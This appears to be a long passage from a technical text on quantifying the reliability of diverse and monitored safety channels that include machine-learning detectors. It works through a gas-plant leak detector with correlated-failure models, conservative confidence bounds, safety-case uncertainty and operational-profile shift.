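*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) explained why programs tend to fail together even if the teams that write them never communicate. For each demand x, let θ(x) be the probability that a program fails on x when it is chosen at random from all those that developers might have written. Later work calls θ the difficulty function. It differs from the w(x) of a finished detector, which is always 0 or 1.

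The expected PFD of one version is the mean of θ over the operational profile, E[θ]. On a particular demand x, two separately developed versions both fail with probability θ(x)². Over all demands, the probability that both fail is therefore the mean of the square:

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is the product of the two PFDs. The second is the variance of the difficulty, which is zero only if all demands are equally difficult. Any variation makes the pair's PFD higher than the product.

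Suppose a tenth of leaks have a difficulty of 0.1 and the rest have a difficulty of 0. Each channel then has a PFD of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Both channels fail with probability 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.001, ten times the 0.0001 obtained by multiplying the two PFDs. The squared mean difficulty contributes 0.0001 of the 0.001, and the variance of the difficulty contributes the other 0.0009. Any leak the first channel misses must be one of the hard ones, so the second channel misses it with probability 0.1 instead of 0.01.

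How much a second channel helps depends on how concentrated the difficulty is:

| Share of leaks that are hard | Difficulty of those leaks | PFD of one channel | PFD of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 2% | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 1% | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Measuring one channel's PFD cannot distinguish these cases, because it is 0.01 in all of them.

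Adding more voting channels can make failure more likely. On a demand with a difficulty of 0.6, one version fails with probability 0.6, but a majority of three fails with probability 0.648, and this probability approaches 1 as the number of versions grows. When voting helps, it helps less than it would if failures were independent. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, a single version has a failure probability of about 0.0002. A majority vote among five versions would bring this below 10⁻⁹ if failures were independent, but it takes 17 versions with the variation in difficulty that they assume.

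Experiments support the model's main prediction. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes the best known experiment, in which Knight and Leveson had 27 programs written separately at two universities and ran each on a million test cases. The programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. On average, groups of three programs with a majority vote were still about ten times more reliable than single programs, although some groups were less reliable than some single programs. Such averages can help a plant owner decide whether to buy a second channel, but they are weak evidence about the particular pair installed.

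### Channels designed to differ

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both versions come from the same development process. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allowed the processes to differ, so that each has its own difficulty function. The probability that both versions fail is then

E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If a tenth of leaks are hard for process A and a different tenth are hard for process B, no leak is hard for both, so the pair never fails, although each channel still has a PFD of 0.01. If half of the leaks that are hard for A are also hard for B, the pair has a PFD of 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0005, which is higher than it would be under independence but half the 0.001 for two channels from the same process.

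Littlewood and Miller showed that deliberately different designs can, in theory, fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. But engineers cannot simply assume this benefit. Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify claiming the negative covariance it requires in a real application. In the experimental data they cite, the correlation was positive for the Knight and Leveson programs and negative only in a rather contrived case with planted errors.

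The same arithmetic applies to two finished detectors. In the valley plant described earlier, the detector misses plumes against snow, which are 0.3% of leaks, and against low sun, which are 0.1%, so its PFD is 0.004. Suppose engineers add a second detector that misses only plumes against snow. The second detector has a PFD of 0.003, and so does the pair, because both detectors miss every plume against snow. Multiplying the two individual PFDs would wrongly give 0.000012.

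Suppose they instead add a detector that misses every leak in fog and no others. Its PFD is 0.046, far too high to use alone. But it catches the plumes against snow and low sun, and the first detector catches those in fog, so the pair misses none of the five kinds of leak. An engineer who chose the second channel by its own PFD would have picked the wrong detector.

### Trained models with shared data, labels or cameras

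For trained models, θ(x) is the share of possible training runs that would produce a model that misses x. It is likely to vary a lot from one input to another, for several reasons. If no training image shows a leak against snow, most runs may produce a model that misses such leaks. If the same people labelled the training images for both models and overlooked faint plumes, both models learn to ignore them. Two networks that shrink images to the same low resolution lose the same small plumes, and frost on a shared camera blocks the view for both models.

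Using two suppliers does not necessarily make the channels independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that build and test software, notes that models from different vendors may have learned from overlapping public data. It measures dependence with the coincident-failure ratio, the observed rate of joint failure divided by the rate expected under independence. The ratio is 1 for independent channels and 10 in the example where a tenth of leaks are hard to detect. A human check can also lose its independence if an operator sees the detector's "no leak" verdict before looking at the picture.

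*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses the term "response diversity" for differences in how components with the same function react to a disturbance. Two networks with different architectures have little response diversity if both fail in fog.

Littlewood and colleagues thought that engineers would probably never be able to estimate a difficulty function, because they would need many separately written versions of one program. This is much easier with trained models, since a developer can train twenty for little more than the cost of computing time. Suppose twenty networks examine 1,000 recorded leaks. All twenty find 990 of the leaks, and each of the other ten is missed by eight networks. The average miss rate is 0.01 × 8/20 = 0.004, so if failures were independent, both networks in a pair would miss a leak with probability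 0.004² = 0.000016. But for each of the ten leaks, 28 of the 190 possible pairs consist of two networks that miss it. The average rate at which both networks in a pair miss a leak is therefore 0.01 × 28/190 ≈ 0.0015, about 90 times the rate under independence. This estimate covers only the kinds of leak in the recordings.

*Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) proposes two measures of this overlap for networks that detect several objects in each image. Coverage is the average share of objects that at least one detector gets right, and certainty is the share that all of them get right. If two detectors both find a person, only one finds a bicycle, and neither finds a dog, coverage is 2/3 and certainty is 1/3. The reliability of any voting rule lies between the two, since voting cannot recover an object that every detector missed. Nagao and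 Machida tested the measures in a driving simulator, on combinations of two and three detectors that used different models or different cameras on the same vehicle.

Coverage is a useful upper bound when engineers choose which detectors to combine. But coverage and certainty both count false alarms as well as misses, so a safety calculation also needs the shared misses counted separately. Nagao and Machida regard a fairly low certainty as a sign of useful diversity. That is reasonable for comparing combinations, but if two combinations have the same coverage, the one with higher certainty has fewer disagreements to resolve and seems safer.

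*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI coding agents as the programmers. The experiment used 69 combinations of agent system, model and programming language. Forty-eight of the resulting programs passed an entry test of 200 cases, and each of these then ran on the same million random inputs. At least two programs failed on 429 inputs, 3.7 times the roughly 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The same few kinds of bug appeared across languages and agents, often where the specification was difficult or ambiguous.

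Majority votes among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups never failed. A group can fail only where at least two programs fail, so it can have at most 429 failures. The other 5,452 groups averaged about 416. Most groups therefore either avoided the shared bugs completely or were affected by nearly all of them, and those affected were no better than an average single program.

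The ratio of 3.7 comes from written programs, so it cannot be applied to image networks. But if changing the agent, model and language left this much overlap, retraining the same network with a different random seed seems unlikely to remove it.

### A simple channel that may be perfect

Overlap between the failures of two channels doesn't matter if one channel never fails. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) consider a complex channel A beside a channel B that is simple enough that it may be perfect, meaning that it would never fail however long it operated. Their work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Its main protection system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it had no faults, but the backup is hard-wired and much simpler.

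Let p_A be the PFD of channel A and p_B the probability that channel B is imperfect. The argument has three steps:

- If B is perfect, the system never fails.
- If B is imperfect, assume the worst, which is that B fails whenever A does. The system then fails exactly when A fails.
- B's perfection is a fixed property and does not vary from one demand to the next. If p_A is known, learning that B is imperfect therefore does not change the probability that A fails on a given demand.

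It follows that

system PFD ≤ p_A × p_B.

If the leak detector has a PFD of 0.0046 and there is a 5% chance that the second channel, B, is imperfect, the bound on the pair's PFD is 0.0046 × 0.05 = 0.00023. The multiplication is valid because p_B is the probability that B is imperfect, not the probability that it fails on a given leak. If the engineers knew only that B fails on 5% of leaks, those could include every leak that the detector misses, and the pair's PFD could still be 0.0046.

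The 0.00023 is an average over the engineers' uncertainty. If B is perfect, the true figure is zero, and if B is imperfect, it may be as high as 0.0046 at every plant with the same design.

The advantage over testing is considerable. To show at 95% confidence that B catches at least 95% of the leaks that the detector misses, B would have to catch all of 59 such leaks. A detector that misses 0.46% of leaks produces 59 misses in about 12,800 leaks, which is nearly as many as the 13,000 or so needed to demonstrate a failure probability of 0.00023 for the pair directly. Evidence that B is perfect comes mainly from its design. It can include a formal specification, a machine-checked proof that the implementation meets it, and tests without a failure.

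Littlewood and Rushby consider probabilities of imperfection between 0.01 and 0.0001 credible for thoroughly verified channels, but acknowledge that nobody has experience assessing such probabilities. One failure in the final tests invalidates the claim, and the developers must then replace the channel.

Some doubts affect both channels, such as whether the engineers have correctly understood which leaks are dangerous. Littlewood and Rushby collect these in a probability C that both channels are certain to fail, which gives

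system PFD ≤ C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B,

where P_A and P_B are the averages of the assessors' beliefs about p_A and p_B. In their example C is 0.00001, P_A is 0.001 and P_B is 0.01. The bound is about 0.00002, half of it from C. They took this value of C from a limit that British nuclear guidance recommends for claims about common-cause faults. It would barely change the result for the leak detector, but a doubt of one in a thousand would raise the bound from 0.00023 to 0.0012.

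Engineers often have confidence bounds instead of averages. *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*, by Littlewood and Povyakalo, addresses this problem, and Littlewood and Rushby quote its rule as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If engineers are 95% confident that the detector's PFD is below 0.0046 and 90% confident that B's probability of imperfection is below 0.05, they can be 85% confident that the system's PFD is below 0.00023.

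### What perfection has to cover

One possible backup for the leak detector is a flow comparison, which does not need images. It uses a meter at each end of the pipework and a small hard-wired circuit that closes the valve if clearly more gas enters than leaves. Fog, snow and bad labels do not affect it.

This channel is perfect only if the circuit, the measuring principle, the threshold and the connection to the valve are all correct. A proof that the circuit correctly compares two numbers covers only the circuit. Littlewood and Rushby leave out hardware failures for simplicity, so the engineers must add meter wear to the fault tree separately.

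Small leaks are a more serious difficulty. If leaks below the meters' threshold count as demands, the channel is certainly imperfect. Then p_B is 1, and the bound returns to 0.0046. The engineers can still apply the argument to large leaks alone. Suppose 40% of leaks are too small for the meters, and the detector misses 0.46% of small and large leaks alike. The pair's PFD is then at most

0.4 × 0.0046 + 0.6 × 0.0046 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0020.

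But small leaks are probably harder to see. If all the detector's misses are small leaks, the second channel contributes nothing and the PFD stays at 0.0046.

Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extend the argument to a "quasi-perfect" second channel in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*. If "quasi-perfect" means failing on at most one demand in 10,000, the bound for large leaks rises by at most 0.0001, from 0.00023 to 0.00033.

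Littlewood and Rushby describe two flights on which a specification was the problem. In 2005 two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate computer monitored the fuel levels, but the aircraft's warning system ignored its alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed. One of them could no longer send commands to the pumps but still counted as healthy.

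In 1997 an Airbus A300 stalled and rolled at more than 40 degrees a second. A monitor treated roll rates that high as evidence of faulty data and set off a reset that blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover.

Littlewood and Rushby conclude that how well a monitor's measurements match the hazard is a question of reliability, because the match varies from one demand to the next. A gas sensor that misses leaks when the wind blows the gas away therefore has a probability of failure on demand (PFD), however simple its electronics are. If the wind also disperses the plume that the camera has to see, the two channels will tend to fail together, even when both work as designed.

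### Monitors and fallbacks beside a learned component

Closing a valve makes the gas plant safe, but a moving car has to keep driving until it can stop safely. The monitor that Salako and Muhammad studied is part of a design for this, called doer, checker and fallback. If the monitor rejects the learned channel's proposed manoeuvre, a fallback channel can take over and bring the car to a state of minimal risk. According to Littlewood and Rushby, guidance for aircraft suggests a similar arrangement, in which a system that needs the highest level of assurance can combine a main channel developed to a lower level with a monitor developed to the highest.

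Their bound for a monitored system is

dangerous failure rate ≤ M + F_A × P_B,

where F_A is the failure rate of the main channel, P_B is the probability that the monitor is imperfect, and M is the rate of failures caused by parts that both use, such as sensors. Suppose a car's learned channel makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours and the monitor has a 1% chance of being imperfect. The second term is then 0.00001 per hour. If shared sensors mislead both channels once in 20,000 hours, M is 0.00005 and the total is 0.00006. Improving the monitor could remove at most a sixth of this.

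The bound covers only error detection. If the fallback fails one in a hundred times it has to take over, it adds another 0.00001. It may well fail more often, because the heavy rain that causes errors in the learned channel also makes it harder to stop safely.

A monitor also needs inputs that can reveal the learned channel's errors. The one in Salako and Muhammad's example receives the car's state, the tracks of nearby objects and the proposed path. If those tracks come only from the learned channel, a pedestrian missed by the network will also be missing from the monitor's data, and even a flawless monitor will approve a path through that pedestrian. Catching such errors requires separate sensing, such as a radar check for any obstacle within braking distance. This check is simple but can miss obstacles that reflect radar poorly, so engineers would normally have to treat the monitor as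 a second fallible channel.

When the failures of a learned channel and its monitor are not independent, estimating how often both fail requires knowing the share of the channel's dangerous errors that the monitor misses. Ordinary logs can easily give a misleading figure for this share. Salako and Muhammad give an invented log of 50,000 monitor decisions with two missed interventions. That appears to be one miss in 25,000, but if only 100 of the decisions called for an intervention, the monitor missed 2% of them. It could miss an even larger share of the learned channel's errors, because those tend to occur in the hardest scenes.

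A second channel also adds its own false alarms. When either channel can close the valve, the rate of needless closures can be as high as the sum of the two channels' rates. For a monitored system, Littlewood and Rushby require either very strong evidence against false alarms or mild consequences when they occur. The consequences of a needless valve closure are probably mild enough.

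## Turning component bounds into a claim about the system

The gas plant's target of 0.01 applies to the whole function, but the engineers have a separate figure for each part. They put the hardware at about 0.0054 and, after 650 staged leaks without a miss, the learned detector at 0.0046 at most. These add up to 0.01, but how sure the engineers can be of that total depends on what kind of figure each one is.

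They can't avoid the addition by testing the whole function, because every staged leak closes the valve and so tests it. If the crew stages five leaks a day, the valve is never more than a day past its last test, whereas a real leak comes six months after the last test on average. The trial would measure the detector fairly but greatly understate the valve's PFD. About 300 staged leaks without a failure therefore wouldn't show at 95% confidence that the whole function's PFD is below 0.01.

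### Adding bounds and adding distributions

Suppose first that 0.0054 and 0.0046 are both 95% confidence bounds. Each has at most a 5% chance of being too low, so the chance that at least one is too low is at most 10%. The engineers can therefore claim a total of 0.01 with at least 90% confidence. To claim 95%, they could establish each bound at 97.5% confidence, which takes about 800 staged leaks for the detector and better data for the hardware.

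The 90% is a guaranteed minimum, however the errors in the two figures are related. The total will often be below 0.01 even if one bound is wrong, because the other part is usually well below its own bound. Engineers can account for this with a simulation that draws one possible PFD for the hardware and one for the detector from their full distributions, adds them, and repeats this many thousands of times.

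For the detector, the program can draw from the posterior given by a uniform prior and 650 successes. For the hardware, suppose it draws from a lognormal distribution with a best estimate of 0.0018 and an uncertainty of a factor of three either way, which puts the 95% limit at 0.0054. About 98% of the simulated totals are then at or below 0.01, and 95% are below about 0.0081. The confidence is higher than the 90% from simple addition because the simulation assumes particular distribution shapes and independent errors, which simple addition does not require.

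In fact the plant's 0.0054 is not a bound. The engineers calculated it from best estimates of the failure rates, which can themselves be wrong by a factor of three. If that factor covers 90% of the possible errors for the camera and valve separately, the simulation gives a much less comfortable result:

| What the hardware figure is | Expected PFD of the function | Confidence that the PFD is at most 0.01 |
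|---|---|---|
| 0.0054 is a 95% bound | 0.0038 | 98% |
| 0.0054 is a sum of best estimates | 0.0082 | 75% |
| Best estimates, with a second valve | 0.0033 | 99% |

In the middle case the expected PFD meets the target, but there is a one in four chance that the true PFD does not. The regulator has to decide which of the two matters, and IEC 61508 has not settled the question. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues noted in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011) that the standard gave no guidance on how much evidence supports a particular level of confidence that a system lies in its SIL. They also recalled a proposal to supplement ALARP with "ACARP", under which an operator would have to be as confident as reasonably practicable that a system is safe enough.

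### Software parts that have passed all their tests

Adding bounds gives a higher figure than necessary when the parts are all software and none has failed a test. Suppose a separate program turns the detector's output into a command to the valve, and this program also passes 650 tests. Adding the two 95% bounds gives 0.0092, with 90% confidence. *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2020) shows that the engineers can claim 0.0046 for both programs together, with 95% confidence.

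If the programs have PFDs of q₁ and q₂, the chance that both pass all their tests is

(1 − q₁)⁶⁵⁰ (1 − q₂)⁶⁵⁰ ≤ e^(−650(q₁ + q₂)).

This probability is below 5% whenever q₁ + q₂ exceeds 0.0046, so the tests rule out larger sums directly. If the second program passes 3,000 tests instead, the joint bound remains about 0.0046, because in the worst case all the failures are in the less tested program.

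For other arrangements, Bishop and Povyakalo list the smallest combinations of component failures that disable the system, add up the tests of the components in each combination, and base the bound on the lowest total. Two detectors in parallel, each tested on its own 650 leaks, have 1,300 tests in total and a joint bound of 0.0023. The calculation does not assume that the detectors fail independently, but it requires that they be tested on different leaks. If both were tested on the same 650, the bound would be 0.0046.

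The method can also make diversity look harmful. Say 3,000 tests are spread evenly over three channels, of which two must work. The bound is 0.001 if the channels run identical software and 0.0015 if they run different programs. Identical copies always fail together, so all 3,000 tests count. Two different programs might share a fault that only their own 2,000 tests could reveal. The higher bound reflects weaker test evidence and doesn't mean that identical software is safer.

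A method like this is useful when nobody can assemble the whole system for a long trial. At the Sizewell B and Hinkley Point C nuclear power stations, testers could get the hardware for only one component of the protection system. Hardware failures need a separate calculation, so the gas plant's camera and valve stay in the ordinary sum.

### The chance of missing the next leak

A bound on the PFD is not the probability that the next demand fails. If an assessor is 95% sure that the PFD is at most 0.001, the remaining 5% could lie anywhere above it. Bishop and colleagues worked out the worst case. Let x be the doubt and y the claimed PFD. The most pessimistic belief that fits puts the share 1 − x at exactly y and the share x at a PFD of 1, so the expected PFD is

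(1 − x)y + x = x + y − xy.

For x = 0.05 and y = 0.001, this is about 0.051, or 51 times the claimed bound, and nearly all of it comes from the doubt, x. If we treat the 95% confidence in the detector's bound of 0.0046 as a degree of belief, the result is 0.054, more than five times the target for the whole function.

The mean under a uniform prior after 650 successes is 1/652, or about 0.0015. That figure depends on all PFDs being equally plausible before the test, and on the test leaks being independent and representative. The figure of 0.054 requires no assumption about the 5%. It is too pessimistic if the confidence comes from the test, because a detector with a PFD of 1 would have missed the first leak.

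Bishop and colleagues give a formula for how quickly further successes reduce the worst-case expected PFD. Suppose the assessor is 95% sure from other evidence that the detector's PFD is at most 0.0046, and the crew then stages fresh leaks. The worst-case expected PFD falls from 0.054 to about 0.0064 after ten successes and 0.0050 after fifty. It cannot fall below 0.0046 unless the assessor states a further belief, for example that the detector might have no faults.

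Their work was partly a response to the licensing of Sizewell B. The main protection system originally had to have a PFD of at most 0.0001, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the plant's safety case found that 0.001 would be enough. One argument at the time was that reasonable confidence in 0.0001 made it safe to treat 0.001 as the true value. Under the formula, without further tests, the assessor would have to be 99.91% sure that the PFD was at most 0.0001 for 0.001 to be a conservative figure for the expected PFD.

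An expected PFD is convenient because engineers can add it to the other parts' expected PFDs in the fault tree, even if the uncertainties are related. But they should not use it to calculate the chance of several successes in a row. With a worst-case figure of 0.054, the chance of detecting all three leaks expected in thirty years is at least 0.95 × 0.9954³, or 94%. Calculating it as 0.946³ gives only 85%, because that counts the 5% chance that the detector is useless separately for each leak. It should be counted once, since a useless detector would miss all three leaks and otherwise the detector would probably miss none.

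### Doubt about the test itself

The uniform-prior mean of 0.0015 holds only if the test was representative and the testers noticed every failure. As Bishop and colleagues point out, an assessor would not be certain of either in practice. Such doubt enters the calculation in the same way as x. If d is the probability that an assumption is false, the expected PFD is

(1 − d) × (PFD if the assumption holds) + d × (PFD if it does not).

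Suppose there is a 5% chance that the staged leaks were unrepresentative, perhaps because the crew released gas only where it was easy, and that the detector would then miss 10% of real leaks. This possibility adds 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 to the detector's failure probability, which is more than three times the 0.0015 from the test and exceeds the detector's entire budget of 0.0046. To stay within the budget, the chance that the leaks were unrepresentative could be at most about 3%. If nothing were known about the detector's performance in that case, we would have to assume it missed every leak, and the limit would fall to about 0.3%.

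Staging ten times as many leaks in the same places would reduce the 0.0015 to 0.00015 and leave the 0.005 unchanged. At that point it is better to spend money checking the assumption, for example by comparing the staged leaks with records of real ones.

The value of d is a judgement, and Bishop and colleagues concede that doubt about assumptions is generally harder to quantify than the effect of a small sample. Still, others can at least challenge an explicit 5%. Leaving the term out in effect sets d to zero, which is much harder to defend.

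### How a safety case carries the numbers

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Its top claim might be that the gas plant's function meets its target of 0.01, with lower claims about the detector, the hardware and the test data. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) calls a lack of confidence in such an argument "assurance uncertainty". For a failure rate, this means not knowing how much the rate that engineers estimate from samples differs from the rate in operation.

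Burton and Herd sort this uncertainty with a four-level scale from economics:

- Level 1 is the randomness of the events themselves.
- Level 2 is the statistical uncertainty of a measurement, which a confidence interval describes.
- Level 3 is doubt about whether the evidence is complete and valid.
- Level 4 is doubt about whether people understand the structure of the problem at all.

A 95% bound deals only with the first two levels. For the leak detector, level 3 would include weather conditions missing from the test, and level 4 might be a kind of leak that nobody knew could happen. Burton and Herd argue that the gap between estimated and actual failure rates depends most on levels 3 and 4, where numbers become less reliable and engineers eventually have to use qualitative judgement instead. One remedy they propose is therefore to simplify the problem. If engineers cannot define every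 form a pedestrian may take, they can require the car to detect all obstacles, human or not.

In *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, from the British standards body BSI, Hawkins (2025) applies a specification for AI in road vehicles to stop-sign detection. Engineers start with a permissible number of missed signs per 1,000 miles and convert it into a probability of missing any one sign. They then use the frame rate, the braking distance and the way the car combines detections to derive a requirement for the learned component, which must detect and correctly place a stop sign in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres. Two more requirements limit false detections and errors in position.

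Developers train and select models by a single score, so Hawkins translates all three requirements into a mean average precision of at least 0.90. For one class of object, this score is the area under a curve of precision (the share of reported signs that are real) against recall (the share of real signs that the model reports). Hawkins requires a justification that the threshold satisfies all three requirements, but outlines one only for position. A justification for missed signs would be hard to supply, because a model that never finds 10% of the signs and makes no other mistake scores 0.90 and passes, although the original requirement allows it to miss only 5%.

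The example clearly records where each requirement came from, which helps when someone later changes the camera or the speed limit. But it only derives the model's numerical requirements from the system's. Hawkins does not convert the model's measured score back into missed signs per 1,000 miles, gives no confidence level for the score, and assumes that another part of the safety case deals with hardware failures. An assessor would need the converted figure, its confidence level and the analysis of hardware failures to say whether the car meets its target.

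### Subjective logic

Some researchers want to attach a measure of confidence to every claim in a safety case and calculate the confidence in the top claim from the rest. They often use subjective logic, which divides an opinion about a claim into belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, with b + d + u = 1. For r successes and s failures,

b = r/(r + s + 2), d = s/(r + s + 2), u = 2/(r + s + 2).

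The expected probability is b + au, where the base rate a, usually 0.5, is the probability assumed before there is any evidence.

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) give an example in *CUBICS* of a network that detects people in road images. In fog at dawn or dusk, the network found 5 people and missed 17. The opinion that it detects a person in these conditions therefore has b = 5/24 = 0.208, d = 17/24 = 0.708 and u = 2/24 = 0.083. The expected probability of detection is 0.208 + 0.5 × 0.083 = 0.25.

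With these settings, an opinion is the posterior from a uniform prior, written in another notation. The leak detector's 650 successes give b = 0.9969, u = 0.0031 and an expected miss rate of 0.0015, as before. Since u depends only on the number of tests, it would be the same if the crew had staged all 650 leaks on one sunny afternoon, so the analyst has to account for doubt about the assumptions separately.

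*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for handling the conditions that claims depend on. Engineers can keep a claim conditional, such as "the detector meets its budget if the tests were representative", and pass the condition up to the claims above. Or they can remove the condition by combining the claim with an opinion about whether the condition holds, then mark the condition as used so that nobody discounts for it twice. Suppose the detector is 95% likely to meet its budget if the tests were representative, and the tests are 90% likely to have been representative. If the engineers know nothing about whether it meets its budget when the tests were unrepresentative, the default base rate of 0.5 gives 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.905. Assuming that it misses its budget in that case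 gives 0.855. The default is therefore fairly generous, and a safety case should state and defend the base rate it uses.

The rules also distinguish between independent and dependent sources of evidence. Someone has to decide whether two test sets are independent. If the same people labelled both, treating them as independent would count the same evidence twice.

### Separate contracts or an end-to-end number

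CUBICS keeps a separate statistical contract for each learned component and each situation, such as rain at night. A contract combines assumptions about how often the situation occurs with a guarantee about how the component performs in it. New operational data update only the records for situations in which the data may have arisen. If the system assigns an 80% probability to rain at the time of a failure, the record for rain gets 0.8 of a failure and the record for dry weather gets 0.2.

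Herd, Kelly and Trapp chose this design because they think a sound statistical model of a complete system is usually infeasible. Such a model would have to represent every relevant dependence between components, and would be fragile and hard to maintain. They note that industrial safety cases already combine numbers for selected components with qualitative reasoning for the rest.

In their trial, the network found 16,101 of 24,650 people, a detection rate of 65%, but the rate varied by situation. It was also 65% in clear daylight, but 58% in rain at night and about 25% in fog at dawn or dusk, though the fog figure is based on only 22 people. Weighting the situations by their shares and recombining them gave the same 65%, but with 21 times the uncertainty of the pooled figure. Herd, Kelly and Trapp interpret the difference as uncertainty that pooling hides. Much of it probably comes from the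 method, which starts every situation with its own allowance for ignorance, so dividing the same images into about twenty situations multiplies the total allowance by about twenty. The main benefit of separating the situations is that engineers can recalculate the overall rate for a place with more fog.

They also acknowledge that the number of situations grows quickly as engineers add conditions, and that the total leaves out any situation nobody thought of. Most importantly, they tested only single components and left combining contracts across components to future work. CUBICS can therefore supply the detector's entry in the gas plant's sum, but engineers still need the sum to combine the components.

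Other researchers do aim for one number for the whole system. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, use a simulated car that must gain momentum to climb out of a valley and locates itself from images. Their method has three steps:

- From recorded runs, they estimate how often the vision system makes each size of error, as a range and not a single value. This gives a set of possible models of the car.
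- A program calculates the chance of success under the worst model in the set.
- With data from a new environment, they calculate the probability that the car's behaviour there still lies within the set.

The result is a nested guarantee, for example 95% confidence that the system is safe on at least 99% of runs. The two percentages measure different things, so getting a single figure again requires the formula of Bishop and colleagues, which gives a worst-case failure probability of 0.05 + 0.01 − 0.0005, or about 0.06.

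*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction (2025)* uses a related method to compute a set of states that a system will stay within with high confidence. Both methods require the controller and a model of how the system moves to be known, which is more likely for a simulated car than for one in city traffic. They are most useful where an error changes the camera's next view, as when a car drifts out of its lane and its camera then records an unfamiliar scene that the system must interpret. A missed leak at the gas plant does not move the camera, so treating the detector as a single event in a fault tree sacrifices much less accuracy.

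## When the environment, the model or the inputs change

A detector's PFD holds only for one operational profile, and the profile can change after the tests. Suppose the leak detector has a PFD of 0.001 by day and 0.02 at night, and 5% of leaks happen at night. Its overall PFD is then

0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.00195,

well within its budget of 0.0046. If the plant later moves its maintenance work to the night shift and 25% of leaks happen at night, the PFD becomes 0.00075 + 0.005 = 0.00575. That is over the budget, and with the hardware's 0.0054 the whole function reaches about 0.0112 and misses its target of 0.01. Nobody has changed the model. The detector exceeds its budget as soon as more than 19% of leaks happen at night.

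Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, also write the PFD as Σ tᵢqᵢ, where tᵢ is the share of demands of type i and qᵢ is the PFD on that type. If only the shares change, engineers can reweight old test results. If the owner paints the pipework white or the lens gets scratched, the qᵢ change too, and the old results no longer apply.

The formula also gives a way to prepare for change. If a test contains a larger share of hard demands than operation will, and the qᵢ are the same in both, the PFD in operation can't be higher than in the test. A test with 25% night leaks therefore supports a claim for any site where a smaller share of leaks happen at night, as long as night is the harder condition. However, an acceptable detector is more likely to fail such a test. The detector above would have a 28% chance of finding all of 650 staged leaks if 5% of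 them were at night, but only a 2% chance if 25% were.

### Comparing live images with training images

SafeML is a family of methods that watch for such changes by measuring how far the data reaching a model differ from its training data. Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, used it in a simulated platoon, a line of self-driving vehicles behind one with a human driver. A neural network reads speed-limit signs, and SafeML checks each image in four steps:

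- It collects the image's pixel values in red, green and blue, and those of the training images for whichever sign the network reported.
- For each colour it calculates the Wasserstein distance, which is the average amount by which pixel values must shift to turn one distribution into the other.
- It resamples the data many times to find how often chance alone gives a distance at least as large. This share is the p-value.
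- If the p-value for any colour is 0.01 or less, it flags the image as unreliable.

A Bayesian network, a set of variables linked by conditional probabilities, combines the flag with the vehicle's speed, its distance from the vehicle ahead and the quality of its sensors. It then gives a probability for each of six states, from "fully safe" to "critical ML failure". When SafeML flagged an image and everything else looked normal, the critical state was the most likely, at 54.08%, and the vehicle fell back to simple distance-keeping. Without the SafeML check, the critical state had a probability of about 4%, even when the vehicle had misread the sign.

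The 54.08% is the same for every flagged image when the vehicle is below the reported speed limit, whether the reading was right or wrong, because the Bayesian network receives only a yes or a no. It is therefore not the probability that the sign was misread. In the ten cases that Arshadizadeh and colleagues list, SafeML flagged all six misread signs and two of the four that the table lists as correct. Their text treats the other two as misread signs that SafeML missed. They worked mainly with misread images, so the false-alarm rate on ordinary signs is unknown.

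A distance between distributions is a poor guide to errors. In a greyscale image of 640 by 480 pixels, a faint plume that brightens 500 pixels by 50 levels shifts the brightness distribution by a distance of at most 0.08 levels. A cloud that darkens every pixel by 10 levels shifts it by 10 levels, over a hundred times as much, though the detector may still work well. Shuffling all the pixels would turn the picture into noise without changing its brightness distribution.

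Some distances do limit how much the failure probability can change, but only loosely. One is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in all the shares. When night leaks go from 5% to 25%, this distance is 0.20, so the PFD of an unchanged model can rise by at most 0.20. That guarantees only that the new PFD is at most 0.202, although it is actually 0.00575. The distance would have to be below 0.0027 to guarantee that the detector stays within its budget.

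Almost all the gas plant's images show no leak, so a monitor that compares images would not detect a shift in leaks from day to night. The camera would still record the same number of night images. The shift would show in the times of the leaks, but only very slowly at a plant that has one leak in ten years.

### Updating the failure rate for each condition

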